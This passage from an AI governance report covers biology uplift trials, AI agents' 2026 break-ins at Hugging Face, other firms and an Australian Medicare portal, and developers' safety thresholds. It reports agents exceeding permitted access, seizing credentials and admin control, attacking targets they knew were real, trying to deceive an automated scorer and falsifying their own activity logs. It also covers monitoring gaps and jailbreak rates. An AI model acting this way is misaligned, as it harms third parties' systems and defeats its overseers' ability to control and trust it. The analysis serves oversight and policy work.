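Study designers also have to choose the task. Participants could answer exam questions, write a plan or do laboratory work, and AI may help with each to a different degree. A study can test only a few of the routes to a weapon, and another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

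Finally, the authority has to decide how much uplift is too much. There is no biological basis for choosing a particular number, and the experts at the risk-modelling workshop thought "meaningful uplift" was too vague to enforce. A legislature might choose a doubling because it is easy to remember. The largest laboratory trial so far gives an idea of what enforcing even that threshold would involve.

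### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in Massachusetts trying to teach themselves the skills needed to produce a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the team blocked AI tools on their devices. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology.

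Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and five goals, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, and the team registered completion of all three as its main measure before the trial began.

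Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

The team had expected far more people to succeed. It planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

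There are signs that AI helped with parts of the work. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked. On one basic skill, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, and they got there about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They did this because so few people had succeeded, so the estimate deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. It also describes a typical single task, and an attacker would have to complete all of them.

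Suppose the law had banned the release of any model that doubled novices' success. Both intervals include 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so whichever side had the burden of proof, the authority or the developer, would have lost. Nobody can attribute the result to a particular model or developer either, because participants could switch between three companies' models and received two new ones during the trial.

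Such strong models may have helped so little partly because their advice was often bad. Participants in the AI group sent about 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the RAND research institute have since analysed the participants' transcripts and found frequent bad advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, which makes the result less reassuring, because newer models can give better advice even if users' hands-on skills don't improve.

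The trial could overstate or understate the risk of real attacks. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the tasks separately, so even the nine people who completed the core sequence had not carried out a whole project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study between sessions, as a determined attacker would.

### How many volunteers a verdict needs

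Statisticians usually design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its "power") and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If the success rate is p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, each group needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% and 5%. For a doubling from 5% to 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 430. The two groups together need some 860 people, more than five times as many as the laboratory trial had. The same formula gives these numbers for other effects:

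| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5 | about 50 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | about 430 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 | about 1,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | about 2,300 |
| 10% | 12% | 1.2 | about 3,800 |

A law that specified a ratio would therefore be hardest to enforce where success is rarest, as it is in weapons work. The last row applies to a developer that would have to show how its new model compared with a slightly weaker predecessor. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their interviewees, and the median study had 110 participants.

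Trials like this take too long to run on every new model. A laboratory with room for 153 people at a time would need almost six eight-week rounds, or about 45 weeks, to put 860 people through the same programme. Four new frontier models came out while the original trial was running, according to one of its researchers (METR, 2026). At that rate, about twenty more would come out before the larger trial finished. A model can also change during a study. One researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* found that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

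Researchers need fewer participants if they measure success at an easier task. If 40% succeed without AI and 60% with it, fewer than 100 people per group are enough. They can also score how far each person got, so that people who failed still provide data. But an easier task is less like building a weapon, and the authority would have to explain why success at the task indicates success at building one.

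The METR post suggests running trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a good set of exam questions. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, since setting up the trial took four people more than a year. The proposal makes sense only for models that a company hosts, because it can partly reverse those releases by tightening the safeguards.

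Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could presumably pay for such a programme. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, and one of its two aims is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. If regulators used its results, they would be relying on research partly funded by the companies being tested. The laboratory trial had a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund it and commented on the design but had no authority over it.

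### Cheaper tests, and what they predict

Anyone can rerun a set of exam questions on a new model within hours. One widely used set, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. At its release in April 2025, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the best human virologists.

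Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, which scored twice as high as the experts on the written exam. Yet novices with access to it did no better on the core sequence than those without. Hong and colleagues suggest one reason: experts write the exam questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. This single comparison, from a trial with nine successes in total, is good evidence that exam scores can overstate practical help, but a regulator can't use it to tell how large the gap is or whether it is closing.

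Studies in which people work with AI on written problems fall between the two. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without AI and 22% for experts without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

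The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in each group. The accuracy rates were 17% with AI and 5% without, a ratio of about 3.4. If a law set the limit at a fourfold uplift, the models would exceed it by the odds ratio but not by the ratio of accuracy rates.

The results also varied with the task. On one long problem, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given everyone the most important published paper on the subject, so AI could no longer help by finding it. They also report accidentally leaving out part of the instructions. AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On one set, the best model scored 49% alone, while the assisted novices scored 25%. A study of how people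 use AI today may therefore understate what they could get from the same model once they learned when to trust it. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice questions.

There is very little evidence of this kind about the models of 2026. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates drew up plans for causing a biological catastrophe. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the judges did not consider even the best plan fully workable. The ratio of 1.7 looks modest, though these participants started much closer to real competence than the novices did. No laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model appears to have been published, so nobody knows whether better models have begun to close the gap between results on written tests and results in the laboratory.

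Companies' own studies are also hard to interpret. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Developers usually justify this on security grounds, since a full description of the task could help an attacker. An outside auditor would need access to the details withheld from the public.

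Another inexpensive method is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous answers out of a model. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes a *New York Times* report in which several specialists said they had succeeded. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and would not enable real-world harm.

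Both sides could be right, because red-teaming has no comparison group. An expert can recognise an alarming answer but can't tell from it whether a novice would have found the same information elsewhere or could have used it. Red-teaming is better suited to finding particular failures in a model's safeguards, which an average over 150 people might hide.

### Regulating by proxy

A government that can't measure uplift in time could base its rules on something it can measure, such as a model's exam scores. The case for this is fairly strong. The tests are quick enough to run before each release, and the harm they are meant to prevent may be irreversible. Safeguards also take months to build, so a developer that waited for a trial to prove danger would start too late. The METR post therefore recommends that companies have working safeguards ready before any trial shows they are needed. OpenAI,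 Anthropic and Google all strengthened theirs in 2025 as a precaution, without proof of uplift.

The objection is that exam scores are useful mainly while models are failing. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, so a low score is good evidence of safety. But a high score doesn't establish that a model would help, as the laboratory trial showed. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested later, scored 26.9% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average of 22.1%. A ban on models that outscore experts would therefore have covered the leading models of the past two years, including those that made no detectable difference to novices' success on the core sequence in 2025. Officials could raise the threshold, but they would have no more evidence for the new one than for the old one.

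Proxies can also miss real danger. Trials with novices may reveal a danger too late, because experts could use advice that beginners can't follow. A question set written for chatbots would probably not detect the danger from specialised biological models, which can be small and may not answer questions in words.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens when a model crosses the mark. If the developer has to add filters and watch for misuse, a false alarm means that some legitimate researchers get refusals, and scientists told the *Times* that tighter limits could slow medical research. If nobody may release the model, a false alarm removes a product that millions of people use, and the developer will demand proof that a model with that score is dangerous. Exam scores are therefore a reasonable basis for a capability threshold but a poor one for a red line.

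Governments can also regulate the physical steps of building a weapon, which doesn't require an estimate of uplift. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to articles listed by Homeland Security Newswire. RAND recommends restricting access to AI while also screening materials, detecting misuse and preparing a response. Screening works the same way whether a customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook, but it restricts suppliers and their customers and doesn't limit what an AI system may be able to do.

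## Incidents: the events of 2026 read against the proposed lines

In the replication experiments, researchers told the agents what to do and owned the machines the agents acted on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other people's computers, which nobody had intended. The damage was far from catastrophic, but the Beijing wording can now be tested against real events.

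### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had never planned to release.

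METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation that included a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received unsolvable exercises. They worked out the secret answers within hours, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. The attack was mainly a search for information about that scorer. OpenAI's version ran no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

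According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator control over a cluster of machines. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, and no sign of tampering with the public models. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this came after OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

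Most judgments of the attack came from the companies involved. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first disclosure and later described it as a warning shot. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-written database entry that does not represent the organisation's official views, classifies the breach as direct harm to property. OpenAI locked the research model away, tightened its controls and paused some training.

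### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own hacking evaluations. It started on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest run was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

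In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after identifying the company as real in its written reasoning. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

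Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, when it was still trying to reach one of them. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic was also discussing an independent review with METR.

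### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not undergoing a hacking test, when it broke into a government website on 19 June, Australian time. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On the Medicare site, it read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese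 reveals* (2026).

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public security tips at the agency that runs Medicare, and staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese announced it on 24 September.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese calling the incident "obviously unacceptable" and his deputy, Richard Marles, calling its impact "relatively minor". Marles also said that the agent's dealings with other government sites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal", but the documents tabled two months later describe the failed attempt on the Institute's site. A failed attempt leaves little for a victim to find, so early judgements of how serious the incident was depended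 heavily on what OpenAI had reported.

The agent broke no current law, and the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a press report. The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations but did not release its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

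### Did the agents cross the Beijing lines?

The verdicts below come from an analysis of the published facts, not from the investigators, a regulator or the scientists who signed the Beijing statement.

| Case | Cyberattacks | Power seeking | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Crossed, if possible losses count | Crossed | Attempted, but not consistently |
| Anthropic's tests | Probably not crossed: limited damage | Arguable: the prompt set no limit on where to look | No evidence |
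| Medicare portal | Not crossed: minor damage | Crossed only if any unauthorised gain counts | No evidence |

The cyberattack line concerns the ability to cause "serious" losses without human help. No human chose the real targets or helped attack them in any of the three cases. The agents' degree of autonomy is still debatable, because those in the first two cases had instructions to hack something. Anthropic's models also had false information about where they were. The Medicare agent had only a research question, so its intrusion, which did the least damage of the three, is the clearest example of an attack that nobody asked for.

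The companies describe the damage in servers, files and credentials but give no monetary figure to compare with "serious". If only actual losses count, the Hugging Face attack is a borderline case. But the line is a capability limit, so what the agents were able to do should count too. Agents with administrator control of production machines could probably have deleted data or tampered with models that other companies use. On that reading, OpenAI's research model crossed the line.

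It is less clear that the model did so as a single "system". METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some took risks with their own exercises to gather information for the group. An evaluator who tested one copy in a properly sealed environment might have judged it to be under the line. A usable version of the line would have to specify how many copies may work together, and with how much computing power.

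Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, against poorly protected targets. This is evidence that they could harm a careless company, but not much evidence about whether they could harm a well-defended one.

Of the five proposed lines, the Hugging Face agents most plainly crossed the one against "unduly" gaining power, although its wording had looked the vaguest. OpenAI had given them permission to install software packages, but they also collected administrator accounts and other people's credentials, and by 19 July they controlled a research cluster inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI, some had stopped working on their own exercises and were gathering access and information that might be useful to the group.

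These facts supply the baseline that "unduly" lacks. Any access beyond what a machine's owner has granted is undue, and an investigator can establish this from permission records without a theory of power. But the baseline ignores scale. By this test, the small file that the Medicare agent created on a government server is also an undue gain, although nobody would call it power. The baseline also doesn't help where permission is unclear. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where its models could look. Mythos 5 tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account, but its task description did not say whether that was allowed.

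The deception line covers only systems that can mislead their overseers "consistently". METR reports that the Hugging Face agents did extensive research into altering or deleting records of their own activity. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. That is not "consistently", but the investigators could count only the falsifications they found, so the true share may be higher. The agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer about how they had solved an exercise, which is narrower than hiding their abilities from OpenAI.

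For weeks, OpenAI misunderstood what its models could do, mainly because the staff who saw the early signs did not convey their significance. The agents' written reasoning was often frank, and one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. In Anthropic's case, people accidentally deceived the models by telling them something untrue.

### Who crossed the line, the system or the developer?

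The Beijing text is about what systems may do, but a government can only penalise people and companies. If the cyberattack line is a capability limit, OpenAI crossed it when it trained the research model, starting in May or June. Nobody could have known at the time, and the company found out by running the sort of test a regulator would have required.

If the rule instead forbids the act, OpenAI is answerable because its model broke into Hugging Face. The facts make OpenAI's responsibility easy to argue. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted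 its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

At least three parties could be blamed for the Anthropic incidents. Irregular supplied the environments, which were connected to the internet, Anthropic failed to check them, and Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising a real company. A rule about the system's behaviour would single out Opus and might excuse the research model, which stopped, while a rule about results would treat the two models the same.

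Ordinary criminal law usually requires a person who meant to do wrong, and the Medicare case has no obvious one. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants to rule out the defence that, in his words, someone "did not know the computer was loaded". That would make the company answerable for failing to prevent the act.

### How long it took anyone to find out

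The developers and the victims usually learned of these intrusions well after the event, and the public learned last.

| Case | Intrusion | Developer identified it | Victim knew | Public knew whose AI it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 21 July |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | From 27 July, from Anthropic | 30 July |
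| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI | 24 September |

Only Hugging Face caught the intruder by itself. The registry that hosted Mythos 5's package removed it automatically, but that did not lead anyone to Anthropic. In the other cases the victims depended on the developer to search its own logs, recognise what it found and decide to tell them. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, disclosure in Australia was entirely at the companies' discretion. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report.

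Anthropic's search also gives a rough estimate of how rare such events are in testing: six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A regulator who watched 300 runs chosen at random would have had about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. By the formula for clean records in the theory section, it would take some 70,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that low. The rate reflects the test setup as well as the models, since the intrusions also needed a faulty network setting, and four of the six runs used the same scenario. Still, the industry has kept very few counts of near misses, and this one exists only because the company stored its transcripts and went back to read them.

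OpenAI claims that live monitoring would have been much quicker, and that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, but OpenAI made it after improving its monitors with the hindsight of the investigation. An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

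Outside investigators came in after the incident, on terms OpenAI set. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

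The investigators write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had some 1,300 very long transcripts to review and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for fuller investigations into the causes of such incidents, and these could take weeks or months.

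An authority enforcing a red line would need more than this, including the right to choose which records to examine. It would still depend on the developer having kept them. A country testing nuclear weapons doesn't control the network of seismic stations that monitors the tests, whereas most of the evidence about these agents was on the computers of the company under investigation.

### Would better containment have been enough?

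The incidents can support the case for red lines. Agents did several of the things the Beijing scientists wanted to rule out, and no human told them to. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Better isolation at a few companies would not help with a model anyone can download. If the ability itself is the danger, a limit therefore has to apply before release.

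The opposing view is that the companies ran dangerous tests carelessly. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, and that a clearer prompt might have kept them off the internet. OpenAI measured how readily its model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion because it implies that their products are safe. A hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to the 700 agents that joined the attack, would still leave about seven.

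For Anthropic's incidents, I think the containment view is mostly right, because with the network closed the same models would not have attacked any real systems. The view is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI did have containment, had just repaired it, and lost it again within about a day of restarting the tests. It fits the Medicare case badly, because that agent was doing research on the open internet and could not be sealed off, so it needed to stop when a website refused its request.

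It is also hard to see which of these incidents the Beijing lines would have prevented. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so a ban on releasing dangerous systems would not have applied to it. A ban on building them would have applied, but an inspector would have had to run hacking tests to discover the violation, and the agents escaped during a hacking test. Until someone can predict a model's abilities before training it, such a ban needs rules on how to contain the tests.

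A narrower line could apply the owner's-consent test, suggested earlier for replication, to any break-in. It would have produced the same result in all three cases without anyone having to estimate a loss or define power. It would not have stopped the first intrusion, but it would have given OpenAI a legal reason to halt its tests in May, two months before the attack, when its agents began using other people's Hugging Face credentials. It would also have penalised Anthropic for incidents the company found only because it looked, so it would need the reduced penalty for self-reporting discussed earlier.

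## What developers did when their own thresholds were reached

No law required OpenAI to halt its hacking tests in the summer of 2026, but the company already had its own written rules about when to stop. Most frontier developers publish such rules as safety frameworks, which are the closest thing to red lines now in operation. In 2025 and 2026, several models reached the thresholds in these frameworks or came so close that their developers could not tell whether they had.

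### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, leading developers agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable unless mitigated, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Until governments finish that work, each company sets its own thresholds.

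The Seoul promise not to develop a model limits the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. A company may keep increasing the model's capability as long as it strengthens the safeguards enough to keep that risk below a fixed level. A capability limit, by contrast, would apply however strong the safeguards were. OpenAI writes in the change log to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

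The decision then depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but sets no numerical limit on its likelihood. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group, decide when they do.

One feature of the frameworks resembles a ban. All of the early frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards fall short.

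### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to such harm, and the safeguards must be in place during development too.

OpenAI sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a hazard has to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible in its effects. Requiring hazards to be measurable leaves out some of those that worried the Beijing scientists. Self-replication and the ability to deliberately underperform in tests are on a separate research list without these levels.

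Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the framework in April 2025, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

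On paper, this is stricter than an ordinary capability threshold because no standard exists for the developer to meet. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard, without outside approval.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many Astra tests. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack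 and the early evidence about Astra.

The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. A restricted release began within days, with a small group of testers getting the advanced hacking abilities first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the filters on the general version could interrupt legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity.

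OpenAI seems to have read its definition cautiously. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser, gained full control of a hardened operating system and used two previously unknown flaws during a test. OpenAI could have avoided the designation by arguing that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems.

The evidence for the safeguards is less impressive. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 got past the model's refusals. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made eight would have a roughly even chance of at least one success (0.915⁸ ≈ 0.49). OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitors accounts, so the overall chance should be lower, but the company did not say how low it had to be.

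Whether OpenAI halted development as its framework required depends on the meaning of "halt" and "specified". OpenAI stopped some training but continued smaller runs, and it went from "cannot rule out" to declaring its safeguards adequate in 25 days. The September announcement describes the protections for Astra but sets no general Critical standard for later models to meet. In August, OpenAI had said that the framework still needed to evolve. The company roughly achieved the clause's purpose by slowing down and adding protections, but not in the order the framework set out.

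### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The 2025 version had two thresholds for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain such a weapon and use it, and the second was for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

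In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for the first threshold to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed it. The company said it had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters when test results are inconclusive. The results of the laboratory trial of novices, for example, were compatible with both no uplift and a doubling. A rule that requires proof of danger would allow release without safeguards after such a result, while Anthropic's approach requires them.

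The precaution did not delay Opus 4, which Anthropic released on the day it announced the stronger safeguards. These included filters for a narrow set of weapons questions and better protection for the model's weights. Acting early was a fairly small burden because it meant adding safeguards. A company that had to withhold a product whenever it could not rule out danger would have a much stronger reason to conclude that the product was safe.

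Anthropic dropped the harder commitment, to pause if the safeguards were not ready, when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would hold back a model for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the unconditional pause with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The argument for the change is that a careful company does not benefit the world by stopping alone if a careless one takes its place. One objection is that a company is least likely to have a significant lead when competition is fiercest, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*,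 an Associated Press report. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic will seldom have to pause.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding commitment. But outsiders could not have predicted it from Anthropic's policy, and they would have had no grounds to complain if the company had gone ahead.

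### AI that speeds up its own development

The Beijing line on self-improvement depends on whether humans approve and assist. Companies instead try to measure how much AI accelerates their research. Full recursive self-improvement had not happened by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

OpenAI's framework gives two tests for the Critical level. The first is a research agent better than any human scientist. The second is an improvement of one model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks. A model reaches the much lower High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

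Anthropic tests for a sustained twofold acceleration, which is easier to reach than OpenAI's fivefold one. Anthropic may be near it. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff in autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

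That estimate does not settle whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold. It measures a doubling against last year's pace, not the pace before AI helped at all, and it covers only well-specified tasks, which are one part of research. If AI caused much but not all of the acceleration, its contribution alone is less than a doubling. Someone also has to decide how many months count as "sustained". Honest analysts with the same data could disagree on each of these points.

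Anthropic has also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. The figure is a poor guide to how much faster the work went. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The real speedup could be greater, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if researchers spend their time waiting for computing power.

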